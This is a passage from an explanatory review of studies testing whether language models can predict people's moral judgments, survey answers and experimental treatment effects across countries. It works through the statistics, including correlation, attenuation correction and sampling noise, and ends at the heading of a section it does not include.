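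### Newer and larger models

*Moral Stereotyping* is weak evidence about the models people use now, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-3.5 is older. Later studies suggest that newer models still have the problem, although these studies used different tests.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, a Claude model and a Gemini model on ten personal dilemmas across ten countries and seven languages. On average, the responses were more individualistic than World Values Survey answers (+0.76), with the largest gap for Nigeria (+1.85). Japan was the only country where they were more collectivist (−0.43), apparently because the models followed a traditional stereotype that current Japanese survey answers don't support. All three models adjusted their answers to the country they were given. Using the local language made Claude more collectivist and Gemini more individualistic,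 but had no effect on GPT-5.4.

These were responses to a person with a problem, so they aren't quite estimates of what other people think. A model's advice to a Nigerian woman might be to choose her own husband, even if the same model could correctly predict that many Nigerians would disagree.

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) did ask for estimates in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*. They told 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 3 models, to answer World Values Survey questions as a typical person from each of ten countries. The models predicted the answers of people in the United Kingdom relatively well and did significantly worse on countries less common in training data. Larger models were not clearly better than smaller ones when the prompt gave only the country.

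The researchers picked nine of the ten countries because they lie at the edges of a well-known map of cultural values. This makes the test unusually hard for models that make cautious estimates, since estimates that lean towards the middle are furthest off at the edges.

Other research has found more encouraging results. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) compared about 20 models with two international surveys on whether behaviours such as abortion and drinking alcohol are acceptable. For some of these models, the table shows the correlation between their scores and the surveys across all combinations of country and topic.

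| Model | World Values Survey | Pew survey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .54 | .57 |
| GPT-4o | .50 | .62 |
| GPT-4o mini | .47 | .68 |
| Gemma, 9 billion parameters | .44 | .57 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | .04 | −.04 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | −.33 | −.60 |

(Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and their count is the usual measure of its size.)

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that larger models and models with extra training to follow instructions often match the surveys better. The table only partly supports this. Gemma easily beat two models nearly eight times its size, and GPT-4o was no clear improvement on GPT-3.5.

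The scores also come from two different methods. The OpenAI models rated each behaviour for each country. For the other models, the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to sentences such as "In Egypt, divorce is always justifiable" and "In Egypt, divorce is never justifiable". A sentence can be improbable for reasons unrelated to morals, so Llama 2's −.60 may reflect the method more than the model.

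The survey averages are also flawed, because the researchers replaced missing answers in the World Values Survey with 0, on a scale that starts at 1. If 10% of a country's people decline to answer a question and the rest average 5, the recorded average is 4.5. Countries where people are reluctant to discuss homosexuality would look more disapproving of it than they are.

Even a clean correlation of this kind would partly reflect stereotype accuracy, such as correctly predicting that people generally object to bribery more than to divorce.

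### Scores across many surveys

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets of human answers from more than 130 countries into one test. Instead of an average answer, models had to predict what share of a group would choose each option. The score depends on the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps between the predicted and real shares:

score = 100 × (1 − distance of the prediction / distance of an even split)

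If 70% of people say yes and 30% say no, an even split is 0.2 away from the truth. A model that predicts 60% and 40% is 0.1 away and scores 50. A model that predicts 90% and 10% scores 0, although it is right about the majority. (The real test divides by the average distance of an even split for the whole dataset, which avoids dividing by zero when people are evenly split.)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.8. Scores rose with model size, but giving models more time to reason made little difference. All the questions were in English, and the models are now well over a year old.

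Instruction training, which turns a raw language model into a chatbot, improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as people's answers became more divided, and the training made predictions worse on the most divided questions. Hu and colleagues think this is because the training rewards a model for settling on one good answer. Accuracy also fell when the models had to predict the answers of specific groups, by 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they were and 1.2 points for men or women. The researchers had chosen questions on which groups differed most, so these drops are probably larger than usual.

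### Will more computing power fix it?

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, examined whether the gap will close as companies build larger models. They first tested 85 small models trained on the same collection of web text with different amounts of computing power. The models predicted how groups of people had answered the World Values Survey, and those trained with more computing power made steadily smaller errors (r² = 0.85).

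They then tested 35 larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters, and compared how well each model predicted people in 17 countries and territories with its performance on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. General ability explained 60% of the variation in how well models predicted Canadians, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. The last figure means that a model's general ability is almost no help in judging how well it will predict Pakistanis, not that the models were right about them 6% of the time.

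To see whether training text could explain this, Ziems and colleagues counted how often each place's ten largest cities appeared in a sample of web text. The more often they appeared, the more closely the accuracy of models' predictions for that place tracked the models' general ability (r = .7). Canada was the only Western country among the 17, so the comparison isn't simply between the West and everyone else. Ziems and colleagues name both Canada and China as places where simulated surveys should soon become useful.

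Among the 85 small models, more computing power reliably improved predictions for Myanmar (r² = 0.9), but among the 35 larger ones, greater general ability hardly helped. One possible explanation is that the small models all learned from the same mix of text, so a larger training run also included more text about Myanmar. The larger models came from several companies, which can raise test scores by training on more mathematics or computer code that contains nothing about Myanmar.

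Ziems and colleagues also estimate that 83 times as much computing power could bring the error for Myanmar close to zero. They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the predicted shares match the real ones. The best model's divergence for Myanmar was 0.48, and their calculation assumes that it falls by 0.25 with every tenfold increase in computing power. The divergence can't keep falling at that rate for long, because it can't be negative. If the 0.25 is instead the exponent in the power law that the paper sets out, 83 times the computing power would cut the divergence by about two-thirds, to 0.16, which is still well above zero.

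None of these models had the instruction training that chatbots receive, so the results may not carry over to the models most people use. But the results suggest that a company could make its chatbot much better at mathematics and still leave it about as bad at predicting Pakistanis' moral judgments.

### Giving the model local answers

Abels and colleagues got better results by telling the models more about the people whose answers they had to predict. They took real respondents from a country such as Ghana and turned each person's answers to a few questions about religion, authority and other values into a short written description, called a value persona. A model then answered other questions as each of these people, and the researchers averaged its answers to get a prediction for the country.

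This reduced errors for most combinations of model and country. Errors fell most for countries that are rare in training data, such as Ghana, greatly narrowing the gap with the United Kingdom. Descriptions of people's values worked better than descriptions of their age, sex and education. Once the model had a description of a person's values, adding their nationality made only a modest difference.

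So the models could often work out what people thought about one thing from what they thought about another, even in countries where the models' default predictions were poor. That is more flexible than repeating an American answer. But the information about Ghanaians came from surveying them, so the method doesn't show that the models knew much about Ghana, and nobody can use it for a country without a survey. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, which covered 125 countries, similarly found that the models' accuracy depended almost entirely on a single figure the researchers had supplied.

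Value personas didn't fully solve the problem of too little disagreement, as the simulated Ghanaians' answers still varied less than those of real Ghanaians. The usual remedy is to raise the "temperature", which makes a model's less likely answers more likely, but this also pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. Suppose a model answers 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 64%, 32% and 4%, for an average of 1.40. Doubling the temperature changes the probabilities to 51%, 36% and 13% and raises the average to 1.62.

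Abels and colleagues corrected this by giving each answer a new probability proportional to

p^(1/T) × e^(βr)

Here p is the old probability, T is the temperature and r is the answer's number on the scale. They choose β to keep the average unchanged. In the example, the probabilities become 66%, 28% and 6%, and the average returns to 1.40 with slightly more spread than at the start. Across the survey questions, this brought the range of simulated answers much closer to the range of real answers, but it can't correct an average that was already wrong.

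## Forecasting how people respond to experiments

The surveys of moral values recorded what people thought at a single point in time. Health agencies and advertisers often also want to know what would change people's answers. Experimenters test this by randomly assigning people either to a group that sees a message or to a control group that doesn't see it. The difference between the two groups' average answers is called the treatment effect.

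A model that gives a culture's usual answer for both the treatment and control groups forecasts treatment effects poorly, because it predicts that no message has any effect. To do better, it has to take account of the message.

Suppose 52% of a control group support a carbon tax, compared with 56% of people who read an argument for it. The real effect is 4 percentage points. Here are three models' predictions:

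| Model | Control group | Message group | Average error in the two answers | Predicted effect | Error in the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the message | 51 | 51 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Too high for both groups | 70 | 74 | 18 | 4 | 0 |
| Overreacts to the message | 50 | 59 | 2.5 | 9 | 5 |

The error in a model's predicted effect is its error for the message group minus its error for the control group. A model that is 18 points too high for both groups gets the effect right because its errors cancel. The model that overestimates the effect predicts people's answers most accurately, even though its prediction of the effect is the least accurate.

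Cultural knowledge could still help a model forecast effects, because people share beliefs about persuasion as well as about carbon taxes. American text contains a lot of advice on how to persuade Americans, such as telling one person's story instead of quoting statistics. A model that learned this advice might often pick the more persuasive message for Americans but the less persuasive one for people elsewhere. Accurate forecasts therefore show that a model does more than repeat American opinions, but it may still rely on American ideas about what changes people's minds.

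### Seventy American experiments

The strongest evidence that models can forecast effects is Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. The original experimenters had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only favorable results.

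The researchers gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical Americans, along with the experimental messages and survey questions, and asked how these people would respond. They then calculated effects from the simulated answers as they would from real ones. In this working paper, the predicted effects had a correlation of .85 with the actual effects.

Nature published the study in 2026. The final archive had 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation was again strong, and prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download, also did well. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people, a tougher comparison than in the study of American manners, which compared the models with individuals. According to the economist Steve Bickley, GPT-4's forecasts combined with people's were more accurate than either alone.

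GPT-4 was much worse at predicting how large the effects would be. Bickley puts its estimates at around twice the real size. This kind of error doesn't lower the correlation, so the predictions could still help a campaign choose which of several messages to run, but not decide whether any of them is worth the money.

Halving the predicted effects may not work for clicks on headlines, even if it corrects overestimates for opinions in surveys. For Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, how often a typical user would click on different versions of news headlines. The effects they calculated from its predictions were only 39% as large as the real ones, so halving them would have increased the error.

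Exaggeration also makes it hard to tell whether a message works at all. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Cui and colleagues that had LLMs repeat 156 experiments. The LLMs reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of main effects. They also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where the human participants had shown none. Both figures are maximums and may come from different models. But a model with both rates would predict a significant effect about equally often whether or not the effect existed, so its prediction would be almost no evidence for the effect.

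The Nature paper also covers 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many interventions at once. Across their 606 effects, GPT-4's correlations were lower, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

This drop doesn't have to mean that GPT-4 understood the megastudies less well. Suppose every forecast equals the real effect plus a random error. If the real effects have a standard deviation of s and the errors a standard deviation of e, the correlation between forecasts and effects is

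s / √(s² + e²)

With errors of 2 points, the correlation is .89 if the effects have a standard deviation of 4 points and .45 if they have a standard deviation of 1, even though the forecasts are equally accurate. Interventions that compete in a megastudy often have the same aim, so their effects may well be closer together than those of 70 unrelated experiments. People would also want a forecast most in this situation, since a megastudy is meant to find out which of many plausible interventions works best.

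### New experiments, same country

Some of the 70 experiments had not been published or posted publicly when GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4's predictions still correlated highly with the results of these experiments. Of the 53 studies in the review mentioned earlier, only this one included such a test.

GPT-4 can't have memorised results that nobody had released, so the unpublished experiments are good evidence that it does more than recall published findings. It could still have recalled similar experiments. Researchers often reuse a design that worked, and a model that has read the results for ten vaccination messages can make a decent guess about an eleventh. Human experts also forecast this way, and it's a good method. It should work less well for a new kind of intervention, or in a country where few people have run experiments.

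The unpublished experiments don't rule out shared culture as an explanation for the model's accuracy. Their participants were Americans too, so a model that learned American ideas about persuasion should predict the unpublished results about as well as the published ones.

Comparing groups within the United States provides a small clue. Bickley reports that GPT-4 did broadly well across demographic groups, with some differences in accuracy that favoured white and Republican samples. The racial difference is what you'd expect if GPT-4 had learned more from text by white Americans. But white Americans are the largest racial group in a representative sample, so experimenters measure their average responses more precisely. Unless the comparison corrects for this, even a perfect forecaster would seem more accurate for them. Sample size is a less convincing explanation for the higher accuracy on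 Republicans, since the two parties have similar numbers of supporters.

### One experiment in 62 countries

A better test of the cultural explanation is to forecast the results of the same experiment in many countries. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Its organisers had randomly assigned each person to a control group or one of 11 interventions, such as reading about the scientific consensus on climate change or writing a letter to a member of a future generation.

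The experiment measured three outcomes: belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and the number of trees, from 0 to 8, that participants earned by working on a task. Li and Ji rescaled all three to run from 0 to 100. They had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku simulate every participant from a profile that included the person's country, age, education, possessions and political views. The prompt also contained the text of the intervention for participants who had received one.

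Li and Ji measured how far each model's simulated answers were from real people's answers, and how far its simulated treatment effects were from the real ones. They compared the LLMs with two kinds of regression, a standard statistical method that here predicts a person's answer from a weighted sum of their characteristics.

| | Average error in people's answers | Average error in treatment effects |
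|---|---|---|
| Three LLMs | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
| Two regression methods | 23.0 and 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

The LLMs matched people's answers almost as well as the regressions did, but their errors in estimating the interventions' effects were about twice as large. The LLMs were at an important disadvantage, though, because they had to forecast each effect from the text, while Li and Ji fitted the regressions to real answers from every group in the experiment, including people who had received each intervention.

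Even so, the regressions help show how much error was unavoidable. With 62 countries and 12 groups, each group had about 80 people per country. The regressions missed individual answers by about 23 points, which implies a standard deviation of nearly 30 points if the errors roughly follow a bell curve. Sampling alone would then throw off the difference between two groups' averages by 3 to 4 points. Someone who knew the true effects in every country would therefore do only slightly better than the regressions. The LLMs' errors of about 9 points are far too large for sampling to explain.

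### Good fit as a guide to good forecasts

Before running an experiment, a researcher can check whether a model matches people's ordinary answers, but not whether it predicts the experiment's effects accurately. Li and Ji tested whether a good match in a country indicated accurate predictions of effects there. Across countries, models and prompts, error in matching ordinary answers was only very weakly correlated with error in predicting effects, at .10 (95% confidence interval .01 to .19). For particular models and outcomes, the correlation ranged from −.04 to .22.

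Chile, China and Portugal were the only countries among both the ten where GPT-4o-mini best matched people's answers and the ten where it most accurately predicted effects. Two random sets of ten from 62 countries would share one or two on average. The ten countries where it did worst on each measure had only Morocco in common.

Some of this weakness must come from noise. If each measured effect in a country is off by several points, any ranking of countries by effect accuracy will be unreliable and can't correlate strongly with anything. Li and Ji also found no consistent relationship in two smaller climate experiments, covering 12 and 27 countries, but small samples would make those results noisy too.

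Noise is a less likely explanation for the results for different prompts. Li and Ji chose promising prompts using only the control group, as a researcher without experimental results would have to. The prompt that matched people's answers best gave each model the real answers of six similar people from the same country and experimental group. But this prompt increased the errors in the predicted effects in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome.

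The error rose most for tree planting, from 16.4 to 36.7 points for Gemini and from 8.4 to 44.2 for Claude. An error of 44 points is about three and a half trees out of eight, so large that the models may have mishandled the examples in some crude way instead of misjudging how people respond to climate messages. But a researcher who looked only at the control group would have had no warning of these errors.

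Another prompt told the models to infer a person's environmental values, beliefs and sense of obligation before predicting their answers. It had mixed effects on how well the models matched those answers, but reduced the errors in predicted treatment effects in eight of the nine combinations. The average error fell to between 5.4 and 5.8 points, not far above that of the regressions. So the small models could forecast effects much better than they did by default. But the usual check, how well the models match people's ordinary answers, didn't reliably identify the prompt that helped.

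### From opinions to actions

The models were worst at predicting what people would do. Li and Ji traced part of the problem to how strongly the simulations linked opinions to actions. Among real participants, belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with tree planting (r = .11). In GPT-4o-mini's simulations, the correlation was .39 with the basic prompt and .75 with the prompt about values.

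The pattern was similar for treatment effects. In the real experiment, the effects on belief and on tree planting were almost unrelated across countries (r = −.03), but in the predictions made with the prompt about values, they correlated at .82. That prompt made the predicted average effects more accurate, but it also made people look far more consistent than they are.

Li and Ji suggest that the models learned this from text, because people tend to write about actions as if they followed from beliefs. If that is right, this default comes from how people write rather than from any particular country, and would mislead a model about Americans as well as Moroccans.

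The researchers rewrote three of the interventions to check whether GPT-4o-mini was responding to their content. When they reversed the argument about the scientific consensus, the predicted effect fell by 4.49 points for belief and 3.71 for policy support, so the model clearly wasn't just giving a standard answer about climate change. But its predictions for tree planting showed no consistent pattern. Removing the persuasive parts of the consensus message raised the predicted effect on planting by 3.46 points, while reversing the argument lowered it by only 1.27.

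Telling the model that actions usually change less than opinions didn't fix this either. For tree planting, the instruction reduced the error by about 2 points for the consensus message, barely changed it for a message about changing social norms, and increased it by 8 points for an exercise in which people wrote as their future selves. Such a general instruction doesn't help a model distinguish interventions that lead to action from those that don't.

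### Which countries benefited

The earlier studies of manners and morals mostly found that models matched Western answers better, though the results were often more complicated. Li and Ji found part of the same pattern. Their improved prompts brought simulated answers closer to real ones mainly in countries with more internet use, better English and less inequality, and in members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They found no such pattern for treatment effects.

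This complicates the idea that models are simply more accurate about the West. From text written in rich countries, a model may learn what people there think without learning much about what changes their minds. A model can also be badly wrong about opinion in a country and still predict an experiment's effect correctly, if its estimates for the treatment and control groups are off by the same amount in the same direction.

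But finding no pattern is weaker evidence than finding one would have been, because with about 80 people per group in each country, random variation could easily hide a modest Western advantage. Li and Ji also note that the national samples may not represent every country equally well.

### Why the two studies are hard to compare

The results of the study of 70 American experiments and the climate study seem to conflict on whether LLMs can forecast effects, but the studies differ in too many ways to tell whether they really do.

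| | American experiments | Climate experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 119,330 people in the United States | 59,508 people in 62 countries |
| Main models | GPT-4 | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Claude 3 Haiku |
| Outcomes | Survey responses | Two kinds of opinion, and tree planting |
| Main measure of effects | Correlation | Average error |
| Result | Strong correlation, but effects about twice too large | Errors of 8.7 to 9.4 points |

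This apparent disagreement could come from the measures alone. A model that predicts twice the real effect every time has a perfect correlation but large errors. If climate messages move opinion by 2 or 3 points, a model that predicts no effect is off by only 2 or 3 points, while one that ranks the messages perfectly but triples their effects is off by 4 to 6. Correlations also fall when the real effects are close together, as they may be for 11 interventions with the same purpose.

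The outcomes measured also favour the American study. There, GPT-4 had to predict answers to survey questions, while much of the error in the climate study came from predicting tree planting. Each tree is worth 12.5 points when the count is converted to a 100-point scale, so small mistakes about behaviour look large.

The three models in the climate study are cheap, lightweight versions, and all the models in the table are now well behind the best ones. Li and Ji say that larger or newer models might do better, but cost can push users towards smaller ones. Stanford's *Experimental Results Forecaster*, a public demo that accompanies the American study, runs GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4 to save money. It predicts effects only for adults in the United States, so it stays within the population that the researchers tested.

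To find out how much of GPT-4's success depended on American participants, you'd need to have one model predict the results of experiments that use the same messages and questions in several countries, with enough people in each to measure the effects precisely.

### American, Saudi and Emirati respondents

*Beyond WEIRD* (2025) used GPT-4 to simulate people in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates answering survey questions about sustainability, financial literacy and women's participation in the labour force. The survey measured existing opinions and tested no intervention, but the results help explain how a model's errors in predicting opinions can differ from its errors in predicting an intervention's effects.

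On average, the simulated answers were reasonably similar to the real ones in all three countries. Correlations across the full set of questions tended to be weaker for the two Gulf countries, as you'd expect if GPT-4 had less information about them. But GPT-4 portrayed people in all three countries as more progressive and more financially literate than they were, and this bias was stronger for Americans than for people in the Gulf countries.

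In Cronbach's terms, GPT-4 was better at predicting which questions would get higher answers from Americans, but its answers for them had a larger bias in one direction. The weaker correlation for Saudis would matter more if you wanted to know which policies they like most, while the bias would matter more if you wanted to know how many Americans hold progressive views.

A bias cancels out of an estimated treatment effect if it is the same in both groups. That may be why GPT-4 made simulated Americans too progressive in this study but still forecast the effects of messages on Republicans relatively well in the other. The two studies used different questions, so this is only a possible explanation.

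### When a match carries over

Whether a model that matches people in one setting can replace them in another depends on how the two settings are related. Hullman and colleagues set out two conditions, based on work by Ludwig and colleagues.

One condition is that the model didn't train on the scenarios used to test it, because its accuracy on familiar scenarios would overstate its accuracy on new ones. This is hard to check with the most capable commercial models, because companies rarely release their training data. Researchers can use experiments newer than the model, as in the American study.

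They can also list every scenario they care about in advance and test a random sample. For example, the study of American manners had 555 scenarios. Accuracy on a random 100 would be a fair estimate of accuracy on the other 455, even if the model had memorised some, because both sets would contain about the same share of memorised scenarios. But a random sample only represents the list it came from, so if all the ratings came from Americans, the test gives no estimate of accuracy in Japan.

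The other condition is that the model's errors don't distort the comparison the researcher wants to make. In a simple regression, the bias in the estimated effect is

covariance of Z and the model's error / variance of Z

Here Z is the variable of interest. If Z is 1 for people who saw a message and 0 for people who didn't, this equals the average error in the message group minus the average error in the control group, as in the carbon tax example. If Z is 1 for Saudis and 0 for Americans, it is the average error for Saudis minus the average error for Americans.

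You can't check this condition without real answers from both groups. Hullman and colleagues point out that a researcher who could be confident it held would no longer need the simulation. They therefore think simulations alone are unsuitable for confirming a hypothesis, but can help researchers choose which experiments to run. Small effects are a problem even for that use. In one set of simulated social interactions they describe, LLMs correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and both failures were among the smaller effects.

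They recommend instead that researchers survey some real people and use their answers to correct the simulation. Suppose a model simulates 10,000 Saudis and their average answer is 60. Researchers also survey 200 real Saudis, whose average answer is 52, but the model predicted 61 for those same 200. The model's prediction for them is 9 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 9 = 51. This works even for a model with a strong Western bias, as long as the 200 people are a random sample of the population that the simulation covers, so a survey of 200 Americans could not be used to correct a simulation of Saudis.

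So far, simulated answers have added little to real ones. Hullman and colleagues cite a study that combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. The combined data was at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions. In two large social surveys, adding simulated answers to 100 real ones helped as much as surveying up to 14 more people.

The gain is small because individuals are hard to predict. With n real answers and a very large number of simulated ones, the best possible correction makes the sample worth about

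n / (1 − r²)

real answers, where r is the correlation between the predicted and real answers of individuals. A gain of 13% corresponds to an r of only about .34. GPT-4's correlation of .85 in the American experiments doesn't promise a bigger gain, because that figure describes average effects on whole groups, and here the model has to predict one person at a time.

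## Social judgments re-labelled by volunteers from 87 countries

Researchers can test how well labels from one rater pool hold elsewhere by asking other people to label the same items, which is called re-annotation. In 2022 and 2023, researchers re-annotated a set of everyday moral judgments from Americans and compared the new labels with the original ones and with the answers of two AI models. One of the models, Delphi, had learned to make moral judgments from the same American dataset.

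### A model of American judgments

Delphi is a language model trained on 1.7 million moral judgments to judge everyday acts. It labels "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues built it at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and describe it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). The public demo received more than four million queries.

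About 1.5 million of those judgments come from a single dataset, which Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Social Chemistry 101*. They took 104,000 one-sentence situations from two Reddit forums, a collection of short stories and the advice column Dear Abby. Paid online workers then wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about these situations, such as that it is rude to run a blender at 5 a.m. Delphi's developers generated more examples from these rules by turning them into questions, adding context and reversing judgments, so the 1.7 million examples represent far fewer separate opinions.

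The labels also don't always match the workers' own opinions, because workers had to record the judgment a rule expressed even if they disagreed with it. Workers could register disagreement only by estimating what share of people would agree with the rule. The highest option, for more than 90%, was "universally true", although Forbes and colleagues had limited their study to English-speaking cultures in North America. They acknowledged that some acts, such as kissing someone on the cheek as a greeting, are much more acceptable in some cultures than in others.

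### How Delphi scored 92.8%

Jiang and colleagues reported that Delphi correctly judged 92.8% of examples it hadn't seen in training, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, graded the models' answers to 1,000 examples. Three workers decided whether each answer was plausible, and the majority's verdict counted.

This is a lenient test. Someone who thinks it's rude to ignore a friend's phone call might still find "it's okay" a plausible answer, and then both answers would count as correct. The researchers didn't collect demographic information about these workers, but recruited them from the same sort of website that supplied the training labels. A model that had learned only the usual American answers would probably do very well.

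The comparison with GPT-3 also exaggerates how much Delphi had learned about morality. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-3's accuracy rose to 82.8% when its prompt included examples. So most of its deficit came from the lack of examples showing what kind of answer the researchers wanted. GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples.

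Delphi's verdict on an act can change with the context. It judges that killing a bear is wrong, that killing a bear to save a child is okay, and that killing a bear to please a child is wrong. To test this, the researchers wrote 259 situations with varying amounts of context. When they added context to a simple situation, Delphi's judgment always moved in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5% of cases it also moved by the same amount. This is some evidence that Delphi can predict how judgments change with circumstances, at least for people like those who trained it.

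Delphi's judgments about other cultures are accurate only some of the time. It correctly labels kissing on the cheek as a normal greeting in France and a rude one in Vietnam. But it labels eating with your left hand as normal in India or Sri Lanka, where many people find this unclean and offensive. Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi mainly reflects the views of part of the US population, and its training labels came mostly from educated, white American workers.

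Delphi's developers also narrowed their description of the model. In 2021 they presented it as predicting "people's ethical judgments", but by 2025, when the work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the abstract described it as predicting the judgments of "US participants". The narrower description fits the evidence much better. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of the original paper, had counted 16 uses of the word "diverse" in it. It also argued that even a representative collection of judgments would only describe what people believe, while a machine that hands out verdicts also reinforces those beliefs.

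Tests like Delphi's are common. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that the evaluations focused mainly on whether models match human judgments in carefully chosen scenarios.

### Asking other people

The re-annotation came from Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*. Three of the five researchers had also worked on Delphi. They collected 16,299 labels for 600 items from 1,096 volunteers in 87 countries. Half the items were examples of possible hate speech. The other half were acts from Social Chemistry, for which 612 volunteers supplied 11,294 ratings in four steps:

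1. The researchers selected 300 acts that Social Chemistry's workers had marked as controversial, meaning that they expected about half of people to agree with the judgment.
2. Volunteers came to LabintheWild, a website where people take part in studies to learn about themselves, and gave the country they had lived in longest.
3. Each volunteer rated up to 25 acts on a five-point scale from very bad to very good. After each rating, they saw how an AI and other people from their country had answered.
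4. The researchers sorted countries into nine cultural regions, averaged each region's ratings of each act, and correlated these averages with Social Chemistry's labels, Delphi's output and GPT-4's answers.

They also calculated Krippendorff's alpha (α), which measures how much raters agree. It is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

| Region | Ratings | α | Social Chemistry | Delphi | GPT-4 |
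|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 8,289 | .51 | .76 | .61 | .74 |
| Confucian | 528 | .42 | .75 | .58 | .74 |
| Baltic | 140 | .41 | .73 | .72 | .71 |
| Catholic Europe | 452 | .28 | .64 | .59 | .68 |
| Orthodox Europe | 426 | .39 | .56 | .58 | .67 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | .48 | .65 | .57 | .67 |
| West and South Asia | 413 | .40 | .63 | .60 | .59 |
| African-Islamic | 316 | .20 | .54 | .49 | .47 |
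| Latin American | 281 | .33 | .45 | .41 | .47 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that the datasets and models they studied align mainly with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. At first sight, the table supports the conclusion about Western people. GPT-4's answers correlate at .74 with the ratings of people from English-speaking countries, but only at .47 with those of people from the African-Islamic and Latin American regions.

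Some results fit less well. GPT-4 matched people from the Confucian region, which includes China, Japan and South Korea, as closely as it matched English speakers, and more closely than it matched people from any part of Europe. Delphi's best match was with the Baltic countries, even though its training labels were American. When the researchers grouped volunteers by religion instead of region, GPT-4's correlation was .72 for Muslims and .73 for Christians.

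GPT-4 also gave only its own answers, which the researchers compared with the answers from every region. They did not ask it to estimate what people in Morocco or Mexico would think.

### What a few noisy ratings do to a correlation

People from English-speaking countries gave about 28 ratings per act. The other regions had far fewer, which would lower their correlations even if GPT-4 matched everyone equally well.

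Each rating is the region's true average for that act plus the rater's personal deviation. Most of these deviations cancel out across 28 ratings, but with only two, they can easily make an act the region mildly approves of look worse than one it mildly disapproves of. GPT-4 can't predict these chance reversals, so they make its answers look less accurate.

If α is the share of the variation in single ratings that comes from real differences between acts, then 1 − α is noise. Averaging k ratings keeps the real differences and divides the noise by k. The reliability of the average, R, is the share of its variation that is real:

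R = α / (α + (1 − α) / k) = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. Random noise lowers a correlation by a factor of √R on average, so you can estimate what the correlation would be with unlimited ratings from the same kind of people:

corrected correlation = measured correlation / √R

Statisticians call this the correction for attenuation. For the English-speaking countries, k is 28 and α is .51, so R is .97 and √R is .98. The corrected correlation for GPT-4 is .74 / .98, or about .75. The correction is small because, with so many ratings, there was little noise left to remove.

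Santy and colleagues didn't make this correction, and making it for the African-Islamic region takes some guesswork. If the region's 316 ratings were spread over all 300 acts, or about one per act, the corrected correlation would be 1.05. A real correlation can't exceed 1, so either the ratings weren't spread that way or one of the inputs is inaccurate.

You can estimate the number of acts behind a correlation from its published p-value, after undoing the adjustment that Santy and colleagues made for testing many groups. A p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least that strong if there were no real relationship, and it depends only on the correlation and the number of items, which here are acts. The African-Islamic correlations seem to rest on about 64 acts. That is about five ratings per act if all 316 ratings were for those acts, and fewer if some were for acts left out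 of the calculation.

The table shows the results of the same method for five regions, first with the largest number of ratings per act that the p-values allow and then with only two ratings per act.

| Region | GPT-4, as published | Most ratings per act | Corrected for that number | Corrected for two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | .74 | 28 | .75 | does not apply |
| Confucian | .74 | 6 | .82 | .96 |
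| Baltic | .71 | 3.5 | .84 | .93 |
| African-Islamic | .47 | 5 | .63 | .81 |
| Latin American | .47 | 5 | .56 | .67 |

If GPT-4's true correlation were .75 for both English speakers and people from the African-Islamic region, you'd expect to measure between .43 and .56 for the African-Islamic region, given two to five ratings per act and an α of .20. The actual result of .47 falls within that range.

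That doesn't show that GPT-4 matches the two groups equally well. With only 64 acts, the 95% confidence interval for the published correlation of .47 runs from about .25 to .64. Even assuming exactly five ratings per act, the corrected correlation could be from .34 to .86. GPT-4 might match people from this region much worse than it matches English speakers, or slightly better.

Noise explains the Latin American result less well. Those raters agreed with one another more, so if the true correlation were .75, the measured one should have been between .53 and .63, but it was .47. But the confidence interval for that result is also wide and includes the expected values.

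A small number of ratings doesn't guarantee a low correlation. The Baltic region had only 140, yet GPT-4's correlation there was .71. Volunteers gave about 18 ratings each on average, so the Baltic ratings probably came from about eight people and the African-Islamic ratings from about 17. That is too few people to support strong conclusions about either region, especially since they all chose to take an online test about AI and morality.

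### What the correction assumes

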